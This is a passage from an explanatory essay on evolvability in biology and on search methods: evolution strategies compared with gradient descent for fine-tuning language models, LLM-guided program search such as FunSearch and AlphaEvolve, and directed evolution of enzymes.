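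A second experiment shows the difference between present and future success more clearly. Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy of the sequence, cut their population size by a factor of 30, and gave them only 24 hours per round. Most lineages got through the first round by losing the extra copy, and all of these went extinct in the next. The lineages that lasted had changed type by gaining copies instead. Both changes worked equally well in the first round, but only gaining copies made the next change easy. After ten rounds, the survivors had eight extra copies on average.

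The switch also helped with other adaptations. In rounds where mat-builders had to stop making cellulose, 21% of the changes made by the switch came with an additional mutation, compared with 6% of changes made in other ways. Some of these additional mutations increased fitness. The switch probably helped because bacteria that change type early have more time to acquire other improvements.

The paper on the experiment calls natural selection a blind process. This is more accurate than the Max Planck Society's press release, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), which presents the experiment as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. The repeated sequence can slip whether or not a change of type would help, so each mutation is as blind as before. But past selection has made one change far more common, and that change is useful as long as the two conditions keep alternating.

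### Familiar and unfamiliar environments

Barnett and colleagues themselves replaced the lineages that failed. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* that evolvability can also increase without this intervention. They used Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which Lenski's group had studied the evolution of EQU. The programs lived in one of two environments, A or B, each of which rewarded three tasks and penalised the three that the other rewarded.

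After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and tested every version that differed from it by one or two instructions. There were more than three million versions of each program. They counted how many were perfectly suited to the opposite environment:

| How the environment changed | Median number of mutants suited to the opposite environment |
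|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Between A and B, about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Between A and B, about every 30 generations | 45,803 |
| At random among 64 combinations of rewards, about every 30 generations | 16 |

Suppose a population in environment A contains two equally fit programs, one that a single mutation could adapt to environment B and another that would need several. When the environment changes to B, the first is more likely to have descendants that do well. After many switches between A and B, the surviving lineages are close to the boundary in design space between programs suited to A and programs suited to B. The random environments produced no clear increase in adaptability over a constant one, because they had no repeated pattern for the lineages to adapt to.

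Kumawat and colleagues then let mutation rates evolve too. The rate started at one error per 1,000 instructions copied and fell by more than 99% in a constant environment. It hardly changed in populations whose environment switched about every 30 generations. These populations also kept a large supply of mutants suited to the opposite environment.

The two kinds of evolvability helped in different situations. The researchers moved the evolved programs to a new environment that rewarded 127 unfamiliar tasks. Among programs with a fixed mutation rate, earlier experience of changing environments had no detectable effect on how many of these tasks they evolved to perform. But among programs whose mutation rates had also evolved, those from the 30-generation populations reached a median of about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor.

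To find the cause, Kumawat and colleagues transferred the evolved mutation rates into the programs that had evolved with a fixed rate, and the differences between the groups reappeared. The differences disappeared when they gave the ancestral rate to programs whose rates had evolved. The higher mutation rate therefore caused the advantage in the new environment. Easy access to mutants suited to A and B helped only when those environments returned.

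### Evolution as learning

In these experiments, the genome retains information about past environments that affects which variants arise later. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) see this as part of a more general connection between evolution and learning. A learner also changes in small steps in response to rewards, and can use what it has acquired in new situations. They argue that the connection is formal and could explain why evolution produces designs that look intelligent.

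Selection can change which traits vary together. Suppose an animal has two wings and two legs, each of which can be long or short, and past environments have favoured three designs: all limbs long, long wings with short legs, and short wings with long legs. In all three, the left side matches the right. A mutation that makes both wings respond to the same growth signal would then be useful, because later mutations could alter both wings at once. The same is true of the legs.

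Now suppose the environment favours short wings with short legs, a combination the lineage has never had. If both lengths are equally likely, one variant in four has this design when wings and legs vary in matched pairs, compared with only one in 16 if each limb varied independently. The lineage has generalised from past designs to a new one with the same symmetry.

The lineage could instead have evolved a way to produce only the three earlier designs, which would have worked equally well in the past but would not help it produce the fourth. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, compare such "quick fixes" to overfitting in machine learning, where a program fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. So even if evolution is a learning process, it will not necessarily generalise. In Valiant's model, which also treats evolution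 as learning, there are some patterns that evolution cannot learn.

Richard Watson says in a University of Southampton news release that natural selection is enough to produce important features of intelligent problem-solving. According to the release, evolution has the potential to anticipate what future environments will require, as learning systems do. This is reasonable if "anticipate" means producing variants that suit a recurring pattern. *Evolutionary Connectionism* gives the claim a more precise basis, arguing that when selection favours useful correlations between traits, the process is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen some connections in a network.

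Machine learning systems with more adjustable parameters than their data seem to need often generalise better than smaller ones, although older theory predicted that they would merely memorise the data. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) infers from this that more complex gene regulation also makes lineages better at finding general solutions, and suggests that this may have been a major force in evolutionary history. The analogy is a good source of hypotheses, but success in machine learning cannot show that complex genomes generalise in the same way. Testing this would require comparing how simpler and more complex organisms adapt to new environments that share a pattern with earlier ones.

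*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) proposes that networks of genes, chemical reactions or species can adapt by a kind of learning, without natural selection. Selection might then only preserve adaptations that this learning had already found. Many biological networks may meet the basic conditions for such learning, but that doesn't show how much adaptation has happened this way.

Better variation can also be a by-product of selection for something else. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein favoured variants that folded more reliably. These variants tolerated more mutations and evolved a new colour faster when the researchers began selecting for it. Reliable folding was useful from the start, so its later benefit is not needed to explain why it was selected.

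### Why selection for future benefits is weak

A gene that will be useful later must survive until then. Suppose a gene reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 1% but would help their descendants adapt when the environment changes. If the environment stays the same for 1,000 generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers falls by a factor of more than 20,000. Even if half of a population of 10,000 carried the gene at the start, it would probably disappear. If the environment changes after 30 generations, the ratio falls by only about a quarter. Rare environmental changes therefore do little to preserve genes that improve evolvability but reduce the number of offspring.

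Selection between lineages is also usually much slower than selection between individuals, because lineages go extinct less often than individuals die. Barnett and colleagues avoided this problem by eliminating failed lineages every few days and replacing them with copies of successful ones. Without the replacements, all four groups would have died out early. They acknowledge that the setup was contrived and that such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature.

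One common form of this objection assumes that a mutation that increases evolvability brings no immediate benefit. The results weaken it, because the mutations that built the switch were immediately useful. Disease-causing bacteria may face similar conditions outside the laboratory, because they repeatedly pass through small populations and have to keep changing to escape their hosts' immune systems. Many have mutation-prone repeats in genes that affect how they interact with a host. It is less clear how often this could happen in animals, which have smaller populations, longer generations and sexual reproduction.

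What a lineage retains from its past can help only with patterns that continue. Among Kumawat and colleagues' programs, even those whose rewards changed at random had dealt with only the same six tasks, which may have been too few for them to learn anything that applied to the 127 new ones. A wider range of past tasks might allow more generalisation, but new tasks would still have to share some structure with them. A high mutation rate can help without this resemblance, but only by producing more blind trials, most of which fail.

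## Evolutionary algorithms compared with gradient descent

Engineers have run blind searches on computers since the 1960s. These are easier to compare with gradient descent than natural selection is, because the engineer chooses the score and can count every trial. A typical evolutionary algorithm works like this:

1. Choose a code in which to write candidate designs, and a way to score them.
2. Generate a population of candidates at random.
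3. Score every candidate.
4. Pick parents, favouring those with higher scores.
5. Copy the parents with random changes. Many versions also combine parts of two parents.
6. Replace the old population with the copies and return to step 3, until a design is good enough or time runs out.

### An evolved antenna and an evolved circuit

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, which carried an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Hornby, Lohn and Linden had used two algorithms. One evolved a tree of instructions for constructing the antenna, and the other evolved a list of numbers that described it. The researchers built and tested the best design from each, and both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna. A change in the satellites' orbit then changed the requirements. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs,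 the team changed little except the scoring, and within a month it had evolved, built and tested two new antennas, one of which flew. The search still depended on engineers to choose the antenna's basic form and supply the simulator that scored the candidates.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) scored every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose logic cells a user can rewire by loading a new string of bits. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), it took thousands of generations to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock or external components. Some of its cells looked unnecessary, but the circuit did not work properly without them. A few of these cells had no wired connection to the working part, so they must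 have influenced it through some physical side effect.

A human designer would normally treat each cell as a simple switch and ignore such effects, because they vary from one piece of silicon to the next. Thompson's search did not penalise circuits for using them, since it scored every candidate on the same piece of silicon. Retellings of the experiment usually add that the circuit worked less well on a different part of the chip, as one would expect of a design that depends on such details.

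### Evolution strategies

The algorithm above keeps whichever candidates score best, whereas a modern evolution strategy uses the scores to adjust a single set of parameters. It makes many copies of the set, each with small random changes to every parameter, and scores them. It then discards the copies and moves the original towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

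Write θ for the list of parameters, F for the score and n for the number of copies. Each copy i gets its own list of random numbers εᵢ, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. The direction of the step is

$$g \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Take a network with two parameters and a current score of 5. Raising the first parameter by one unit would add 3 to the score, and raising the second would subtract 1, but the program doesn't know this. It tries four copies with σ = 0.1:

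| Change to the first parameter | Change to the second parameter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 5.2 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 5.4 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 4.6 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 4.8 |

For the first parameter, the formula gives (5.2 + 5.4 − 4.6 − 4.8)/0.4 = 3. For the second it gives (5.2 − 5.4 + 4.6 − 4.8)/0.4 = −1. The program has recovered the gradient using nothing but scores. (I chose four changes that balance perfectly. With random changes, the estimate is right only on average.)

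The method also works when the score has no useful gradient. Suppose a network scores 1 if some parameter is above zero and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it doesn't show gradient descent which way to move the parameter. But with σ = 0.1, about 16% of the copies score 1 when the parameter is at −0.1, and about 31% do when it is at −0.05. The average score of the copies rises smoothly as the parameter approaches zero, and the formula estimates the slope of that average.

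### The cost of searching without a gradient

If the score has a gradient, computing it takes far less computation than estimating it. Backpropagation, the standard method, starts from the error at the network's output and works back through the layers, reusing intermediate results. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network once, and it gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter, whether the network has a hundred or a billion.

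An evolution strategy gets only one number from each copy. Its step is a weighted sum of the random changes, so a step based on 30 copies combines only 30 random directions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate the result for a score that changes linearly. With d parameters and N copies, each unit of movement along the gradient comes with a sideways movement of about

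$$\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

To see what this costs, suppose that a network's error is its squared distance from the best setting of its parameters, and that the program always chooses the best length for its step. A step then removes a fraction of the error equal to the squared cosine of its angle to the gradient, which is about N/(N + d − 1). With 30 copies per step, this gives:

| Parameters | Angle between the step and the gradient | Network runs needed to halve the error |
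|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61° | About 80 |
| 10,000 | 87° | About 7,000 |
| 1 billion | 89.99° | About 700 million |

Gradient descent would remove the whole error in one step, using about as much compute as three runs. Using more copies makes each evolutionary step better but leaves fewer steps for the same number of runs, so the total number of runs needed stays near 0.69d as long as N is much smaller than d. The example overstates gradient descent's advantage, because real error landscapes are not perfectly round and training takes many steps with either method. But the number of runs an evolutionary algorithm needs to estimate each step still grows with the number of parameters if they all matter equally.

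### Why a billion parameters can be searched

Often, not all directions affect the score. If only 100 of a billion do, movement along the others does no harm, and halving the error takes about 80 runs, instead of the 700 million it would take if they all did. The program doesn't have to be told which 100 directions matter.

Large language models seem to be in roughly this position after pretraining, their initial training on text. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts such a model to a task, could work as well by adjusting a small number of combinations of the parameters as by adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a later result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters.

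Gan and Isola also propose that useful variants are common near a large pretrained model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar test on 18 models with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. It made 300 random changes to each model's parameters, kept the 20 variants that scored best, and tested those on new problems. In 12 of the 18 models, at least some of the 20 still beat the original. However, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) also improved results without changing the parameters, by adding a fixed random bias to the model's output, choosing the best of these variants and letting them vote. Some of the gains may therefore come from selection and voting rather than from specialised models near the original.

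*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether bigger models need more copies, by training three models on GSM8K with different numbers of copies. After 300 steps, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the score by 0.035 in a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with three billion. The worst case predicts the opposite, but the larger model had less room to improve, which may account for part of the difference.

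### Language models trained with small populations

Until recently, researchers used evolution strategies only on networks with up to a few million parameters, often with 10,000 copies or more. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned models with up to eight billion parameters, using 30 copies. Their main test was Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

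They compared the results with two standard methods of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model produce several answers to each question, and then uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. All methods evaluated the same total number of training questions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by five of their seven models, taking the better of two GRPO versions:

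| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution-strategy run but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model, which should have given it the advantage. The result is less surprising than it looks, because PPO and GRPO also rely on noisy gradient estimates. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the score has no gradient to compute, and both methods have to estimate one from a sample of answers.

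Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, greatly reduced the computation needed for large populations with a method called EGGROLL. A layer of a network may contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters. Instead of drawing nearly 17 million random numbers for each copy, EGGROLL can draw two lists of 4,096 and multiply them together to fill the table. The computer can then do most of the calculation once for all the copies, which made training about a hundred times faster in billion-parameter models with large populations. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate at this width, if the score is close to linear around the current parameters.

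Given the same hardware and time, EGGROLL brought RWKV-7, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to 35% on Countdown, while GRPO brought it to 23%. RWKV-7's architecture needs little memory per answer, so more copies fit on the hardware. With Qwen models, which have a more common architecture, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

Sarkar and colleagues also used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch, with no pretrained structure to make the search easier. Training with their largest population, 1,048,576 copies of the model, took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the backpropagation baseline. The resulting model predicted text slightly better, with an error of 3.40 bits per byte compared with 3.58, but the two networks had different designs and the baseline used a basic form of gradient descent.

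### Replications and objections

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran Qiu's method on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the differences were within about four points, but on Countdown, Llama 1B reached 15.2% with the evolution strategy and 37.6% with GRPO. On the same task, Qwen 1.5B reached 53.0% with the evolution strategy and 56.4% with GRPO, whereas Qiu and colleagues had got only 14.8% from GRPO with a model of the same family and size. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, settings or evaluation may explain this discrepancy. The evolution strategy's large advantage in Qiu's study is therefore not a reliable property of the method.

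Ba and colleagues gave GRPO and an evolution strategy equal amounts of computation and found a trade-off between a model's average score and its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. In their harder setting, GRPO raised a model's average score on four mathematics tests from 47.7% to 52.9%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 49.9%. When the model had 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be right, the evolution strategy scored slightly higher, with 78.9% against 78.0%. The pattern was clearer in their easier setting, where GRPO left models worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

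Researchers also disagree about forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with an evolutionary algorithm and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Progress on Countdown had nearly stopped by about 200 steps, but with further training the HellaSwag score fell to roughly 10% below its best. Training with GRPO didn't cause this decline. Abdi and colleagues attribute the difference to the parameter changes, which were about a thousand times larger than with GRPO.

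The formula for sideways movement predicts large changes. With 1.5 billion parameters and 30 copies, a step goes about 7,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient. If the score is flat in those directions, the movement doesn't harm the task in training, but a direction that is flat for Countdown may still matter for common sense. Ba and colleagues also found large changes, 41 to 44 times those of GRPO, yet their models generally kept their other abilities. The researchers could undo most of the small changes without losing the gains. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues used only 200 training examples. So large changes don't always cause forgetting, but neither study rules out forgetting in a model that goes through many rounds of training.

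*Hyper-ES* (2026) goes further and calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, because almost every random change is nearly at right angles to the direction of improvement. The geometry is correct, but the conclusion follows only if most directions matter, and successful runs by several groups are evidence that they often don't.

Even the need for about 30 copies may be partly an artefact of how Qiu's method rescales the scores at each step, giving them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two copies, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, whether the copies differ by one correct answer or a hundred, so a trivial difference causes a full-sized step. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that without the rescaling, two-copy runs recovered instead of collapsing. Ba and colleagues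 found that rescaling improved their runs, so it may be harmful mainly in very small populations.

### Progress when every copy is worse

Dailey and colleagues noticed that a model can keep improving even when all 30 of its copies score lower than it does. Natural selection could not make progress this way, because a population whose mutants are all less fit is on a local peak.

This happens because the copies go much further than the step that follows. Suppose moving a distance t in some direction changes the score by 5t − 50t². A copy at distance 1 loses 45 points, and a copy at distance 1 in the opposite direction loses 55. Both are worse than the original, but the difference between them shows which direction raises the score, and a step of 0.05 that way gains 0.125. With billions of parameters, all random changes have nearly the same length, so they all lose about the same amount from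 curvature, and the remaining differences in score mostly reflect the slope in each direction.

Dailey and colleagues also tried smaller changes. These produced some copies better than the original, but training was slower because the differences between copies were too small to stand out from the noise. In another test, they moved the model a short way towards the best of the 30 copies and ignored the rest. This worked, but not as well as combining all 30. An evolution strategy therefore generates variants blindly, as evolution does, but also uses information from the variants that fail.

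### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

Sarkar and colleagues proved that the average step of an evolution strategy approaches the true gradient as networks grow, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. Here σ is the standard deviation of the random change to each parameter, and d is the number of parameters. The whole change has a length of about σ√d, so this condition keeps the changed copies of the network close to the original. The score must also be smooth near the current parameters, its gradient must not grow with the size of the network, and neither the score nor its gradient may grow too fast further away. If σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, the average step can diverge even for some smooth scoring functions.

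The theorem concerns an average over unlimited copies, so estimating that average from 30 copies is still difficult. The theorem also does not clearly apply to the language-model experiments. Dailey and colleagues used σ = 0.001, which is more than 80 times 1/√d for their seven-billion-parameter model, and their copies' poor scores show that curvature mattered at that distance.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) covers a simpler search that mutates one network at a time and accepts or rejects each mutation with a probability that depends on the change in error. Mutations that reduce the error are more likely to be accepted, so on average the network moves down the gradient, with random noise. The match with noisy gradient descent is exact only as mutation size approaches zero, and smaller mutations require more steps to cover the same distance.

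For living populations, the geneticist Russell Lande derived a similar equation in the 1970s. If z̄ is the list of a population's average traits and W̄ is its mean fitness, the change in one generation is

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W}$$

The last term is the direction in which the logarithm of mean fitness rises fastest, and G is a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. The equation assumes that traits follow bell curves and that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is. Under those conditions selection climbs a gradient, but G changes the direction of the climb. A trait with no heritable variation cannot respond to selection, however useful a change would be. An evolution strategy avoids this restriction by giving every parameter the same amount of independent variation.

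Evolution strategies and gradient descent both take small steps from their current position to improve a score fixed in advance, without looking ahead. Neither would find the earlier example's 100-bit string, which scores only when complete. Gradient descent relies on backpropagation, which passes through every part of the network, so each part needs a usable derivative and the computer has to store intermediate results. An evolution strategy needs only the final score. This allowed Sarkar and colleagues to train a network made entirely of whole numbers, and to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on hardware where GRPO ran out of memory. An evolution strategy can also test its randomly changed copies of the network on separate machines that exchange only scores, because each machine can regenerate the others' changes from a shared starting number.

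## What changes when the source of variation is informed

Evolution strategies learn from every copy they test, but they still make their changes at random. A human designer usually has a reason to expect that a change will help. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky lists several things that designers can do and natural selection cannot. Each removes a limit on blind search:

| What a designer can do | The limit it removes |
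|---|---|
| Make a part now for use with another part later | Selection does not preserve a part that brings no benefit yet |
| Change several interdependent parts at once | If each change fails alone, a blind search has to wait for a rare combination |
| Learn from a single test | Selection depends on average success over many lives |
| Find the faulty part and work out how to fix it | An overall score does not show which part failed |
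| Decide which ideas are worth testing | Most random changes to a complex design are useless or harmful |

When a program crashes on one input, a programmer can often trace the crash to a particular line and fix it. A blind search would use only the fact that this version scored worse than others. The programmer can also write a hundred parts that do nothing until all of them are in place, which is practically impossible for a blind search.

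A search can have some of these abilities without the others. Several recent systems keep selection but let a language model propose the changes.

### FunSearch

Most random changes to a program's text stop it from running, so engineers who evolved programs had to devise suitable kinds of mutation for each problem. A language model trained on code can write a new version that is at least likely to be valid. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used this in a system called FunSearch, which works as follows:

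1. A person writes a program that scores candidates, and a skeleton of a solution with one short function left to evolve.
2. FunSearch keeps working versions of that function in several separate populations, called islands.
3. It picks two versions from one island, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
4. The language model writes the next version.
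5. FunSearch runs the new version and stores it with its score, unless it fails or takes too long.
6. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each with n coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. The card game Set is a four-dimensional version of the problem, and at most 20 of its 81 cards can lie on the table without containing a valid set. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496. FunSearch found one with 512. The evolved function gave each point a priority, and the skeleton added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set this large, and the experiments used around a million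 samples from the model.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied programs, with an occasional interesting idea. Their results also depended little on which model they used. The mutations therefore drew more on knowledge of programming than on knowledge of cap sets.

People supplied some of the missing insight. A related problem concerns how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions. An evolved program raised the lower bound on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program, noticed that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. The restricted search raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after people had understood what the program was doing.

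### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which can change programs of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Each prompt contains the program to improve, some earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user supplies, such as equations or research papers. A fast model writes many of the proposals, and a stronger, slower one contributes occasional better ones. The system applies each proposed edit, tests the new program and adds it to a database that supplies programs for later prompts. To save time, it can reserve the harder tests for programs that pass the easier ones.

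A single edit can change several parts together. In one illustration, the model enlarges a neural network and, in the same edit, adds a safeguard against overfitting, which is a greater risk in larger networks. A random mutation would be very unlikely to make both changes.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that takes 48. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that used gradient descent to search for such methods, rather than evolving the method directly. Fifteen successive mutations changed the program's starting values, its measure of error and the way it took steps.

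Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that AlphaEvolve had improved a program for correcting DNA sequencing errors, which led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.

Unlike a designer, a model that writes each edit in a single response can't test the edit first or find out which line makes a program slow. NVIDIA's AVO system of March 2026 replaces the single response with an agent that works on the change over many steps, according to *Module*, a University of Virginia course page on coding agents.

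### How much the evolutionary loop adds

Novikov and colleagues removed components one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, the language model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. This version did worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, the problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. A version that used only a small language model also did worse on matrix multiplication, the only task they tried it on. They report an aggregate score for each version, so it's hard to tell how many of their discoveries needed each component.

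*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports tests on packing circles into a square. With 32 circles, only the full evolutionary method beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26, a simpler evolutionary method matched the full one but needed more than twice as many evaluations. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested better-informed variation by having the system search the scientific literature before it proposed changes. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.815 with the literature search, but only to 0.797 without it.

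Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether such systems need an evolutionary loop at all. Their simplest alternative, repeated sampling, gives a model the same request many times and keeps the best program. A second alternative works in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favouring those that scored well. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same family. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. These are four of the nine:

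| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

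The weasel program helps explain why repeated sampling can do so well. Cumulative selection matters in that program because random typing has almost no chance of producing the target line from *Hamlet*. A language model trained on the play could probably write the line on the first attempt. Building on earlier proposals helps less when each new proposal is more likely to succeed.

The kissing number is the clearest exception in the table. Gideoni and colleagues explain that models often write out a set of spheres directly instead of extending known constructions, so they expected gradual improvement to work well on this problem. But AlphaEvolve's lead may also come from a larger budget, since ShinkaEvolve is evolutionary too and did worst. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is imprecise, because cost limited the researchers to one run of it per problem.

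How people set up the problem could matter more than the search method. On an uncertainty inequality, all four methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it.

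Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, added a minimal form of evolution to repeated sampling. In each round, a language model proposes 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, and the best resulting program replaces it if it scores at least as well. This is almost the algorithm that solved the 100-bit string in an earlier section, but with a language model choosing the changes. On circle packing, it beat AlphaEvolve's score after 14 rounds of 512 edits, and no method without this selection step reached the top score. On Erdős's problem, its best run beat every run of repeated sampling. On sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly, and all fell short of AlphaEvolve. With three runs per method, small differences between averages mean little, but keeping the best program clearly helped on some problems, even without the archives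 and separate populations that more elaborate systems use.

Some of the loop's work late in a run may also be possible with less computation. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that on mathematical problems, using a standard method to tune the numerical settings of a program from partway through a run often matched or beat the run's final result. The searches in that study also redid work they had already discarded.

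### Designing and evolving enzymes

Protein engineers have been combining design with blind search for longer. In directed evolution, they mutate the gene for an enzyme, have bacteria produce the variants, and use the best as the parent for another round. In computational design, they calculate an arrangement of atoms that should speed up a reaction and look for a protein that can hold those atoms in place.

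Most early enzyme designs failed. In 2008 Daniela Röthlisberger and colleagues tested 59 designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction that chemists use as a test case, and only eight had measurable activity. Seven rounds of directed evolution then made one of the eight about 200 times as efficient. According to *Ensemble-based enzyme design can recapitulate the effects of laboratory directed evolution*, designed enzymes have typically been several orders of magnitude less efficient than natural ones.

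Another designed enzyme for this reaction, HG3, went through 17 rounds of mutation and testing. Patsch, Schwander and colleagues (2024), in *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, started again from HG3 and tried to avoid wasting tests on bad mutations. The table gives their measurements of each enzyme's efficiency when its target molecule is scarce:

| Enzyme | How researchers made it | Rounds of testing and improvement | Efficiency (M⁻¹ s⁻¹) |
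|---|---|---|---|
| HG3 | Computational design | None | 410 |
| HG3.17 | Directed evolution from HG3 | 17 | 150,000 |
| HG3.R5 | Directed evolution from HG3, with filtered mutations | 5 | 170,000 |

In a typical protein, as few as 1% of single amino-acid changes are beneficial. Patsch and colleagues used software to predict how each of the 5,757 possible single changes to the enzyme HG3 would affect its stability. They tested the changes predicted to make it more stable, together with every change in and around the active site, where the reaction happens. They tested about 1,800 variants per round, and on average five to ten of them helped. The team then tried combinations of the helpful changes and started the next round from the best one.

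The filter probably explains only part of the drop from 17 rounds to five. It removed about 70% of the possible changes, so even if it kept every helpful one, helpful changes would be only about three times as common among those left. The team also benefited from newer methods of making genes to order. Even so, ruling out likely failures is easier than predicting successes, and it can save a lot of testing.

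HG3.17 and HG3.R5 are about equally efficient but share only one mutation. Two enzymes that combined mutations from both were less than 3% as efficient as either, so the two lineages seem to have climbed different fitness peaks. Computational design had found neither enzyme. *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design* points out that it missed HG3.17 even though that enzyme's active site closely resembles the one the designers wanted.

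Design has improved since HG3. *Computational design of serine hydrolases* reports enzymes with an efficiency of about 1,000 M⁻¹ s⁻¹ before any laboratory optimisation, and their folds are very different from those of natural enzymes that do the same job. But the review *Protein engineering* concludes that even improved designs are usually less active than natural enzymes or enzymes produced by extensive directed evolution. Researchers therefore still often improve a design by mutation and testing, as they did with the Kemp enzyme in *Emergence of specific binding and catalysis from a designed generalist binding protein*.

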